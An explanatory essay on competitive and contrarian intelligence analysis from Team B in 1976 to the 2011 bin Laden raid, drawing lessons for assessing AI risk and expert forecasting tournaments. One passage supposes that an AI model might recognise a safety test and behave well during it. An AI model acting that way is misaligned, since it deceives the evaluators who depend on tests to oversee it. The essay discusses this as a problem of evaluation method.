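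According to minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), the members agreed on August 18 to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. Their library of documents would not be complete for another five days. They had settled on a direction very early, but this does not prove that they ignored the evidence, since some members had held senior posts and may have known earlier estimates well.

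The panel's members did not fully agree on how the Soviet Union threatened the West. In September, Graham said that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. John Vogt, a retired air force general, replied that Soviet leaders would rather avoid war and wanted forces strong enough to make the United States reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But nobody on the panel had the job of arguing that the official estimate exaggerated the threat.

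### The three confrontations

The accuracy of Soviet missiles mattered because the United States kept about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in hardened underground silos, which only a very close hit could destroy. Anderson had calculated that the accuracy he thought possible would affect a target almost as much as a tenfold increase in explosive power. Roland Herbst, who spoke for the accuracy panel at a joint meeting of the B teams, said the panel rated Soviet guidance instruments more highly than the agencies did. The panel had no data on the instruments in two of the newest missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19, and relied partly on how hard the Soviet Union seemed to be working on accuracy.

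The panel on air defence had more data than it could study in the time available. One member thought Soviet defences could stop all but about 10% to 15% of an attacking bomber force. The agencies had judged the Soviet Union unlikely to cope with sophisticated low-altitude attacks for another ten years.

After the B teams finished their first drafts, the two sides met formally three times. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the discussions of technical questions the most rewarding. Each side learned from the other, and the two technical panels made a constructive contribution. The discussion of Soviet objectives was more controversial and less conclusive, with little exchange of views, though Pipes's panel offered some useful criticism on technical points. Garthoff is harsher, writing that the process ended without a full confrontation between the opposing views.

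The New York Times reported on December 26, 1976, that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees", but the committee found that this was wrong. Garthoff also thinks the direct effect was small. The CIA became more cautious in writing about Soviet aims, and the military intelligence services, which already held views similar to Team B's, gained an ally. Later changes to estimates of Soviet weapons sometimes resembled Team B's criticisms, but he attributes them to new evidence.

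### The Senate committee's findings

The committee investigated the procedure but declined to judge whose estimates were correct. It thought an outside review was legitimate and the critics had made some valid points. Its main criticism was that choosing members from only one segment of expert opinion had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives.

It also blamed the agencies, which had sent relatively junior specialists to debate "prestigious and articulate" outsiders. A listener at such a debate could easily mistake seniority and confidence for better evidence. The written exchange of comments offered some protection because it gave the junior analysts time to answer.

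Supervision of the objectives panel was "fairly loose". The board and the director had agreed that the panel would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but it spent much of its effort attacking far older estimates. Team B defended this as a way to find errors that persisted when the authors changed. That is a reasonable way to study a forecaster's habits, but it left Team A with fewer rival forecasts to answer.

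Bush and Cherne had told participants to keep the exercise secret, but one-sided and garbled accounts leaked to the press. The committee could not establish who was responsible. The CIA minutes show that on December 2 the panel discussed how to reach a wider audience. Pipes wanted to ask the board to circulate the report as widely as possible, and raised the possibility of publishing unclassified articles. Wolfowitz feared that opponents would use selective leaks to discredit the panel. The publicity made the exercise less useful, because people find it harder to concede a point after newspapers have reported which side they are on.

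The contest also cast the agencies as "doves", which hid wide disagreement among them. In the 1976 estimate, all the military services dissented from the main text because they thought the Soviet build-up was part of a plan for world dominance. The State Department's analysts dissented in the other direction. They doubted that Soviet leaders expected their position to improve enough to change their behaviour much. The committee also criticised the official estimate, calling its discussion of Soviet objectives too brief to be useful.

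Hart, a Democrat and one of three senators who added their own views, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He noted that the agencies could already dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department. He is right that the board wanted a different conclusion. But people with a political motive can still find genuine mistakes, and Anderson's letter did identify real gaps in the evidence.

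Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, defended the choice of members. He argued that it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with past estimates, because the purpose was to learn why those estimates had been so misleading. He said a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet missile lead that never existed. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased, and that the objective test is which side predicts events better.

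A review meant to catch one kind of error can reasonably use people who are likely to notice it, but it then produces a critique rather than a second opinion. The choice of Team B's members made a sombre conclusion likely whatever the data showed, so a reader could learn only from the panel's arguments, as with a devil's advocate, and not from the conclusion itself. The economic case for using advocates also assumes one on each side, and Team A was not an advocate for the opposite view because it had to write a single text for agencies that disagreed.

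Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, objected that nobody can judge the quality of opposing arguments without asking which is true. For ten years, he wrote, the estimates had understated how far the Soviet build-up would go, and dissenters had been confined to "little footnotes". He wanted more separate teams, each making the best case it could. Wallop was right that accuracy matters most, but a government has to choose a procedure before it knows the truth. It can at least ask whether the evidence could change the procedure's result.

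The committee wanted outside reviews to continue, with stricter supervision and panels that represented a broad range of expertise. It recommended replacing individual officers, each responsible for a subject, with a group of estimators who would work together. It said policymakers should "define the questions, not the answers". The committee wanted estimators to state disagreements openly, give the assumptions and evidence behind each view, and point out where an estimate departed from earlier ones.

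Team B made some similar recommendations. It wanted each estimate to set out the arguments for and against every reasonable interpretation and to give each interpretation's likelihood. It also wanted a review of how earlier estimates had turned out, done by analysts who had not written them. Finally, it proposed appointing a new team of outside experts, perhaps every second year, to "play the adversary role" and write a report that the agencies could not revise. That last proposal would have kept the feature the committee most objected to. The shared recommendations are more promising because people who agreed about little else supported them.

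### Who was right

Much of the later evidence comes from Garthoff, whose work the CIA published. He was not a neutral observer, because he had drafted estimates for the agency and later helped negotiate the arms control agreements that several members of Team B distrusted. But many of his figures come from a 1989 internal CIA review, which also found serious errors in the agencies' own forecasts.

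The critics were partly right about missile accuracy. In the early 1970s, the agencies tended to underestimate how accurate Soviet missiles were. When Soviet tests went unexpectedly well in late 1977 and early 1978, the agencies raised their estimates closer to Team B's. By 1983 it was clear that the new estimates were too high. In 1978 the agencies had expected the Minuteman missiles to become vulnerable by 1980 or 1981, but in the mid-1980s they moved the date to the early 1990s.

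The record on air defence is less clear. Garthoff describes Soviet defences as extensive but ineffective against US strategic bombers. He thinks the heavy spending on them puzzled American analysts because they forgot that the Soviet Union also faced the air forces of many nearby countries. His account favours the official view over the panel's estimate of 10% to 15%, but he does not examine the panel's report, and neither claim was tested in war.

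Team B's worst numerical error was about the Backfire, a new Soviet medium bomber. Team B overestimated its range and predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 of them by 1984, but the actual number that year was 235. Vogt had called the Backfire "clearly a strategic weapon", meaning one for attacking the United States, but the Soviet Union deployed it for missions around the edges of Europe and Asia, as the CIA had expected.

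The agencies had made a large mistake of their own on military spending. In May 1976, the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet spending, according to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*. The CIA had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, as Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Ford, so the new estimate did not mean that the Soviet Union had more weapons than the agencies had thought. Team B argued that the needs of the civilian economy were not limiting the build-up and were unlikely to soon, but Soviet leaders had just slowed it. Official figures later put the growth in spending at 4% to 5% a year, until CIA analysts found in 1982 that it had averaged only about 2% since 1976, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. Both sides were too pessimistic, though Team B was more wrong about economic limits.

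Team B's most important claims were about Soviet war doctrine. It argued that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that within ten years they might expect enough military superiority to challenge the West directly. Ten years later, Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for disarmament. Garthoff knows of no evidence that Soviet leaders ever thought they had the means to win a nuclear war, though he accepts that nobody can fully settle what they believed.

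Pipes (1986) still defended his position in *Team B*. He pointed out that Soviet military journals, which had to pass strict censorship, discussed how to win a nuclear war but not the American idea that both sides were safer if each remained open to devastating retaliation. He also thought that accurate missiles and a large civil defence programme made little sense if Soviet leaders accepted that idea.

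The journals are weaker evidence than Pipes supposed. Officers study how to win wars even when their political leaders think a war would be ruinous, so such articles were likely whether or not those leaders thought they could win. In *Team B* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), Michael Krepon similarly warns that analysts who take war plans literally forget that leaders must agree to carry them out. Civil defence was also a poor sign of confidence. The CIA later calculated that even if the Soviet Union fully evacuated its cities and sheltered its people, a nuclear war would immediately kill about 15 million of them.

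Team B also misread missing evidence. The agencies had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and Team B treated this as ominous. But finding signs of such a programme would have made its existence more probable, so a search that found none should have made it at least slightly less probable. Graham reasoned better about another possible threat, missiles on unusually low flight paths, when he said the agencies could expect to detect any tests. People who assess AI models can make Team B's mistake too. Good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence that a model is safe, because the model may have recognised the test, but if bad behaviour would have been evidence of danger, good behaviour cannot be evidence of danger as well.

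Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong. Anne Cahn, a former arms control official who wrote a critical history of the episode, went too far when she said "all of it was fantasy" (quoted in the online encyclopedia article *Team B*). Team B's main criticism of the agencies' method was "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, and Garthoff himself found examples of it. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, for instance, estimators repeatedly underestimated how many medium-range missiles the Soviet Union would build, because they saw Europe as a secondary theatre.

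Later defenders emphasise this contribution. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* credits the panel with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, and argues that some of the same errors persist. Even if that is right, finding a flaw in someone's reasoning does not show how large the error is. Team B replaced the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like Americans with the assumption that they meant what their military journals said, which led it to larger errors.

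The critics may also have been correcting a mistake that the agencies had already begun to reverse. The 1989 review found that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Krepon dates the change later, describing the estimates as too low in the 1970s and too high in the 1980s, with Team B as the turning point. The accuracy figures fit Krepon's account better. Either way, Moynihan's test produced different results at different times. In 1978, he said that the panel's views had gone "from heresy to respectability" in Washington, but by the late 1980s events had counted against those views.

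### Technical questions and questions of intent

Competitive analysis may suit technical questions better than questions about intentions. Missile accuracy is a physical quantity, and both sides could say in advance which test results would change their minds. Evidence about Soviet aims was much more ambiguous, because a government may build missiles and shelters whether it fears an attack or plans one. An assessor of AI should therefore expect a more productive exchange about whether a model can break into a computer network than about whether it would do so unprompted.

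The 1976 exercise is only modest evidence for this, because the panels differed in other ways too. The organisers chose the objectives panel for its views and supervised it loosely, but the committee made neither complaint about the technical panels. Perhaps a more varied panel would have had a useful discussion of Soviet aims. Garthoff thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C", but nobody convened one, so there is nothing to compare Pipes's panel with.

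Team B's errors also do not prove that its procedure was bad. If the board had picked equally alarmed outsiders to review the 1964 missile forecast, they would probably have come closer to the truth than the agencies, whose highest figure was about half the number the Soviet Union eventually built. Even so, their selection would have predetermined the outcome just as much. A panel with only one point of view is right when the official estimate happens to err in the opposite direction, and the government cannot know in advance when that will be. Bush, who had approved the exercise, later concluded that the approach "lends itself to manipulation for purposes other than estimative accuracy", according to the same encyclopedia article.

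In 1976, Team A and Team B saw the same data and had to answer each other, but they barely changed their views on Soviet objectives. This one case is enough to refute the idea that experts will converge under those conditions. The rules let each side decide what the evidence meant after seeing it. An assessor who repeats the exercise with an AI lab and its critics could ask both sides to write down beforehand which test results they expect and which would change their minds.

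## Other challenges to official estimates, from 1973 to 2011

The 1976 exercise was one of several attempts to protect official estimates from their authors' assumptions. Governments also tried permanent devil's advocates, panels of former officials and last-minute reviews by fresh analysts. Some of these critics held more varied views than Team B, but readers still misunderstood a panel's conclusion. The worst failure before the Iraq war was that nobody had checked a key witness, which more debate could not have fixed.

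### Devil's advocates after the October 1973 war

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. CIA analysts had written in that day's bulletin that neither side appeared bent on starting hostilities. William Colby, who had run the agency for a month, told Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, that the agencies had failed to give a clear warning. Both men thought the agencies had failed more from misreading the facts than from lacking them. Colby wanted the agencies to challenge their own consensus automatically, though he later resisted an outside Team B.

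Daniel Graham, a general who would later sit on Team B, took charge of the idea. In January 1974 he had a member of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, then asked how to make the role permanent. His staff's study, finished that November, relied mainly on interviews with current and former managers of analysis. Most managers disliked the proposal. They said role-playing would push the advocate towards extreme positions, many papers had tight deadlines, and analysts could settle disagreements better among themselves. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second view that the agencies had no grounds to endorse.

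Some of these objections were good. Charlan Nemeth's later experiments also suggested that people learn less from a dissenter who is only pretending. But the managers were judging a proposal to criticise their own work, and the study noted that they preferred the options least likely to have a real effect. In February 1975 Graham's successor suggested, as a compromise, that a senior officer play devil's advocate only on estimates that were unusually important, plainly controversial or dangerous if wrong. There is no known record of Colby acting on it. The CIA's director ordered the creation of the Red Cell, a small unit for unconventional analysis, two days after the September 11 attacks in 2001.

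Israel created a standing unit after the 1973 war, inside its military intelligence directorate, Aman. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes the unit, whose job included criticising the work of Aman's research division, which Kuperwasser had run until 2006. Its staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected, and their memos went directly to the head of Aman and all major decision makers. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo criticising their own department. Few did, and Kuperwasser suggests this may be because official assessments already included the analysts' views.

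Three Israeli authors later wrote a history of the unit's first five decades. According to *Intelligence Supervision*, an INSS review of the book, the unit's criticism strained its relations with analysts and made it harder to stay involved in their discussions. Its effectiveness depended heavily on how much the head of Aman trusted the unit's chief. Attempts to copy it in Israel's other intelligence agencies largely failed. The three authors judge the unit by whether it makes analysts compete over the interpretation of evidence, not by whether its own assessments prove correct. Richards Heuer defended structured techniques in a similar way, and the same objection applies here, because a country pays for intelligence in order to be right.

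The unit was right in 2023. Its chief warned four times in the three weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was building closer ties with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. This account comes from a letter he wrote after the attack, when he had reason to stress his foresight. But he said he sent two of the warnings to decision makers throughout the army and government, so many people could have contradicted him.

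The unit's design may help to explain why nobody acted. Kuperwasser says its staff wrote about radical changes for the worse even when the defence establishment thought them unlikely. Suppose such a unit warns of war in 80% of the months before a real attack and in 40% of quiet months. A warning then doubles the odds of an attack, so a reader who had put the chance at 2% should raise it to about 4%. That could justify extra guards but would not overturn a settled view. The staff could make their warnings more useful by including their own estimate of the probability in each one, so that readers could tell a sincere alarm from an exercise.

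Sincere dissenters fared no better. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) recounts that border sentries and junior analysts repeatedly reported Hamas's preparations. One sergeant warned that Hamas was practising an attack plan that Israel had already obtained, and a senior officer replied that it sounded "imaginary". A commander threatened a sentry with court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

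By then the devil's advocate unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger unit would have changed the leaders' minds. The dissenters could reach senior officials, but those officials did not have to answer them. If officials had been required to reply in writing to serious warnings, someone might have had to compare the warnings with the evidence, though Israel's experience cannot show that this would have worked.

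### Two panels on the same missile forecast

In November 1995, US intelligence agencies estimated that no new country would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten the contiguous 48 states or Canada within 15 years. The forecast weakened the case of many Republicans in Congress who wanted a national missile defence soon. According to the Arms Control Association, some members alleged that the agencies had slanted the estimate to justify the Clinton administration's reluctance to build one. Congress ordered an independent review of the estimate and a new assessment of the threat in its defence law for the 1997 fiscal year.

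| | Gates panel, 1996 | Rumsfeld commission, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Robert Gates, former CIA director | Donald Rumsfeld, former defence secretary |
| Who chose the members | The CIA's director asked Gates to chair a panel of seven | Republican leaders in Congress nominated six, Democratic leaders three |
| Question | Was the 1995 estimate sound? | How large is the missile threat? |
| Main evidence | The estimate and its background material | Hundreds of briefings, commissioned studies and three more years of data |
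| Main conclusion | A new country is unlikely to develop its own intercontinental missile before 2010 | North Korea or Iran could have one about five years after deciding to build it |

Both groups were unanimous. In the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), the Gates panel found no politicisation, but called the estimate "politically naive" because senior managers had been too hands-off and had not properly warned analysts how sensitive the subject was. It blamed hasty drafting for many of the weaknesses in the analysis and presentation. It thought the agencies had better evidence than they had presented, such as the more than 20 years China had needed to develop an intercontinental missile.

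The panel also found serious gaps and inconsistent reasoning in the agencies' work. The agencies had paid little attention to Alaska and Hawaii or to shorter-range missiles fired from ships. They had ignored hostile countries' motives for building long-range missiles because the technology was too difficult, but had dismissed cruise missiles, which were feasible, because they saw no motive for using them. The panel wanted a permanent red team to look for ways a missile threat could develop that analysts had not expected.

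In GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), Congress's auditors objected instead that the agencies had worded their main finding with 100% certainty despite gaps in the intelligence. This is compatible with the panel's view, since a forecast can deserve more confidence than its published argument supports without deserving certainty.

The Rumsfeld commission disagreed with the estimate less than the headlines suggested. Richard Garwin, a physicist whom the Democratic leaders had nominated, called the differences "more apparent than real" in *What we did* (Garwin, 1998). The agencies had forecast what would happen, while the commission judged what a determined government could do with full funding and foreign help. Garwin opposed the planned missile defence and wrote that the commission had taken no position on it, so his signature was good evidence that the technical findings were not simply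 an argument for building it. But people who disagree about policy can more easily agree on what is possible than on what is likely. Newspapers that favoured missile defence also cited the report as a reason to build it quickly.

The Gates panel and the commissioners also disagreed about which past programmes were the best guide. The panel looked at China and India and expected years of visible flight tests. The commissioners thought newer programmes would move faster because governments could buy or copy what others had invented. They pointed out that North Korea had apparently tested its No Dong missile only once before deploying and selling it. The agencies had expected to see signs of a new intercontinental missile at least seven years before deployment, while the commission warned of "little or no warning".

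Six weeks after the commission reported, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but the third stage surprised US intelligence agencies. Their next full estimate, in 1999, was more alarming, partly because they had changed the definition of a threat. Thielmann explains in *Rumsfeld Reprise* that they now counted a missile as a threat from its first flight test rather than from when it was ready for use. They also gave more prominence to what "could" happen than to what was likely. A new definition can make a danger appear closer without new evidence, as could happen if an AI assessor changed its threshold for a dangerous capability between reports.

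Thielmann checked the commission's forecast in 2003 and found that no emerging missile power had tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one. He had some stake in the answer because he had worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had publicly taken a milder view. But anyone can check his count. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, seven years after the period covered by the 1995 estimate ended. The agencies and the Gates panel were more accurate about timing than the commission.

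The commission's central claim is still hard to refute. It counted the five years from a government's decision to build a missile, and warned that the United States might not know of that decision for several years. If no missile appeared, the government might not have decided to build one. The claim that a malicious group could build a weapon within a year of obtaining a certain AI model is similar. An assessor can ask for a separate estimate of how likely the group is to try, and for signs that would show it had begun.

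### False witnesses and ignored experts before the Iraq war

In October 2002, US agencies estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. President George W. Bush appointed Laurence Silberman, a Republican judge, and Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, to lead a commission on why the estimate had been wrong. The commission reported in March 2005.

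The agencies had been highly confident that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons, almost entirely because of one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed his claims to a US military intelligence service, which circulated nearly 100 reports. The Germans would not let the Americans question him. In late 2002 a German official told the CIA that Curveball might be making up his claims, but analysts defended him because they found his account detailed and plausible. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, described the mobile factories to the United Nations in February 2003. CIA officers finally interviewed Curveball in 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

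The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group with US funding, openly wanted the same thing. It introduced US officials to defectors, one of whom appeared to confirm Curveball's story. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice in May 2002 that this man was a fabricator. But nobody linked the notice to his original report, and his claims still appeared in the October estimate and Powell's speech.

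False corroboration can make an assessor far too confident. Suppose an assessor gives a claim even odds, then hears two witnesses support it. If the assessor treats them as independent and each one's testimony multiplies the odds by five, the probability rises to 96%. Leaving out a witness known to be a fabricator lowers it to 83%, and if the other witness's word is also worthless, it falls back to 50%.

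Official inquiries disagreed about how much the exiles mattered. The Silberman-Robb commission concluded that sources linked to the Iraqi National Congress had little effect on the agencies' assessments, and reported no evidence that the group had directed Curveball. But the Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2006 that the agencies had used false information from such sources to support key judgements. In either case, distrusting the exile group would not have been enough, because Curveball, the most damaging witness, had no known connection with it.

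Some experts inside the government had disagreed with parts of the estimate. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department, which had the government's best knowledge of centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets, and they were right. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with them and said there was no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The public version of the estimate mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes but did not say who they were, so readers could not tell that the minority included the people best qualified to judge.

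Even good dissenters were right only about some questions. The Energy Department accepted, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the State Department's bureau did not dissent from the main judgement on biological weapons. An assessor who finds a critic right about one of a lab's claims still has to examine the critic's evidence on the next.

Another challenge came from the Pentagon, where Douglas Feith, the head of policy, set up a small group that searched existing intelligence for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. In August and September 2002, officials working under him described a much closer relationship than the intelligence agencies had found. They briefed Rumsfeld, who was again defence secretary, then the CIA's director and White House staff. The White House briefing included a slide criticising the agencies' methods, which the officials had left out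 when they briefed the CIA.

The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2007 that this was not illegal, but that it was inappropriate because the briefings had not clearly shown how far they departed from the agencies' consensus. Feith replied, rightly, that policy officials were entitled to question intelligence. But the organisers in 1976 had at least required each side to show the other its criticisms and let it reply. The national commission on the September 11 attacks found contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but no evidence that the two had worked together on operations.

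The Silberman-Robb commission found that each group involved had left the vetting of sources to others. The military service that circulated Curveball's reports saw its role as passing them on and did not try to establish whether he was truthful. Analysts judged him reliable because his story was detailed and fit what they already believed. The agencies did not make clear to policymakers how much their assessments relied on him. Daily briefings repeated the same few sources under new headlines, which gave the impression of wide corroboration.

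The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgements, though it thought their working environment discouraged scepticism. Its mandate did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence. It recommended common standards for validating human sources and a formal system of contrarian analysis. It specified that the contrarians must not argue only for a harder line, a flaw it saw in Team B.

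### The rules on alternatives and sources

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 had already created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies. It requires the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that the agencies carry out alternative analysis, also called red-team analysis, where appropriate. The law therefore lets officials decide when a challenge is needed, and the people most confident in a mistaken estimate may see the least need for one.

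Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007, sets standards for finished analysis. Analysts must be objective and independent of political considerations, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, consider plausible alternatives, and explain any change from earlier judgements. They must also express uncertainty in consistent terms, such as "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%. Confidence is separate from probability and depends on the quality of the evidence. An analyst could think an event 70% likely but have low confidence in that figure because it relies on one untested source.

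The same directive requires analysts to describe what affects a source's credibility, including its access to the information, motivation, possible bias and expertise, and whether anyone has validated the source. A companion, Directive 206, requires analysts to cite their sources and describe those factors for the reader. They can also add a summary of how strong the sources are overall and which ones matter most to the conclusion.

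Under these rules, readers of the 2002 estimate should have learned that the claim about mobile factories relied mainly on Curveball, an asylum seeker whom US officers had been unable to question. A similar note on an AI lab's evidence might read: "The company ran this test on its own unreleased model, chose which results to submit, and will earn more if the model passes." This is more useful than a general declaration of interests because it applies to a particular piece of evidence. Readers would still have to judge how far to discount the claim, though, and the coin-jar experiments suggest that they may discount it too little. The evidence would also still need to be checked. An accurate note about Curveball would have given readers a reason to withhold judgement until someone had interviewed him.

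The rules are probably still in force in late 2026, though the evidence is firmer for some than for others. The duty in the 2004 act binds the director unless Congress changes the law, whereas the director can rewrite a directive without a vote. Hanauer and Connell, writing in September 2024, treated Directive 203 as current and cited an amendment from December 2022. They also note that US analysts get little or no training in how to warn of unexpected events, so written standards do not ensure that analysts can meet them.

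### The probabilities before the bin Laden raid

In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but nobody had identified him there. Shortly before President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send in a team, Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, had a small group of analysts review the case. They were new to it but had access to the same intelligence as the people who had built it.

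Journalists including Mark Bowden, in *The Finish*, and Peter Bergen, in *Manhunt*, later reported the estimates Obama heard. The CIA's lead analyst put the chance that bin Laden was there at about 95%, others at the agency said about 80%, and Michael Morell, its deputy director, said 60%. The reviewers' estimates went as low as 40%. Morell told the president that the circumstantial case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had been stronger than this one. He thought people differed mainly because those who had recently stopped terrorist plots trusted the analysis, while those who had worked on Iraq were wary.

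Obama treated the odds as roughly even and approved the raid, in which US forces found and killed bin Laden. The review had therefore lowered the bottom of the range without changing the decision. The outcome was 2.4 times as probable under the lead analyst's estimate as under the lowest one. This is only modest evidence that the lead analyst had judged better, because events that deserve a 40% estimate should still happen 40% of the time.

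Calling the answer fifty-fifty also ignored information in the estimates. Estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average about 69%. That may not be the right probability, since all the estimates drew on the same intelligence, but disagreement alone was no reason to move to 50%.

Obama did not need to settle the disagreement if every estimate favoured the same action. Suppose the benefit of finding bin Laden was twice the harm of a failed raid. The raid would then be worthwhile at any probability above one third, and even the lowest estimate, 40%, was above that. If the benefit and harm were equal, the threshold would rise to 50%, and the 40% estimate would favour not raiding. An assessor with a wide range of estimates about an AI model can make the same calculation before spending months trying to narrow them.

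## Forecasts and joint studies by experts who disagree about AI risk

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity can differ by a factor of more than a hundred, compared with a factor of about two for the estimates Obama heard before the bin Laden raid. Since 2022, researchers have asked people on both sides of the AI debate to forecast the same events, argue for weeks or months, and name the evidence that would change their minds. The arguments barely narrowed the gap. Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and both sides expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

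### Scoring and combining probabilities

Researchers often judge a forecast by its Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who calls an event 80% likely gets one of two scores:

- If it happens: (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04
- If it does not happen: (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64

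Always saying 50% earns 0.25, which *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) calls the score of random guessing.

Forecasters get the best average score by saying what they think. A lab employee who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%, where lower is better. Scoring therefore gives people with a stake in the outcome a reason to be honest, but only if they care more about their score than about swaying the assessor.

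Brier scores are of little use for judging forecasts of very rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%, but their expected scores differ by less than 0.0001. An assessor would need about 2,000 unrelated questions of the same kind to be reasonably sure which forecaster was better.

An assessor also has to decide how to combine forecasts, for example when a sceptic puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.12% and a worried expert puts it at 20%. This choice can matter more than anything the experts say to each other.

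| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 10.1% |
| Average of log-odds | 1.7% |
| Average with three times as much weight on the sceptic | 5.1% |

To average log-odds, the assessor converts each probability to odds, averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. This method is sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If the sceptic moved from 0.12% to 1%, the simple average would rise only to 10.5%, but the log-odds average would nearly triple, to 4.8%. Neither method is neutral, so an assessor should choose one before seeing the estimates.

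The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts' judgments unequally, based on how well they answer test questions from their own field. The assessor knows the answers, but the experts do not. For each question, they give a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer. Experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the answer about 90% of the time get the most weight, and those who do badly may get none. The method works only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real one. Someone who can predict next year's score on a coding test may have no special insight into the risk of human extinction.

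### Estimating twice, with a discussion in between

Experts who discuss a question before writing anything down may drift towards the most confident speaker's view. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) guards against this by having participants study the question and each make a private estimate first. They then discuss their reasons and privately estimate again, and the organiser combines the second estimates. IDEA is a variant of an older technique called Delphi, but it does not require participants to agree at the end.

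*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour IDEA workshop on whether a project led by the US government would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. Six professional forecasters gave an average probability of 28%, and five experts on US AI policy gave an average of 40%. The discussion barely changed anyone's estimate. Participants' 90% confidence intervals were wide, running on average from 11% to 61%.

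The organisers had given participants a list of 35 past US innovations to use for base rates. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects on the list but only 23% of the AI developments. A participant's answer could therefore depend heavily on which group they thought future AI would most resemble. Three hours of discussion may not be enough to settle that, though much longer discussions have not done much better.

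### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people. Some were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

Participants first made private forecasts, then discussed them online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the merged groups debated and forecast again. Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that made other people more accurate. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

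The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

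Estimates of such small probabilities can depend on how researchers ask for them. In surveys of the public, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Experts are more used to thinking about small probabilities, but an assessor should still ask them in more than one way.

By 2025, the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including results on four tests of AI ability. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

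| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

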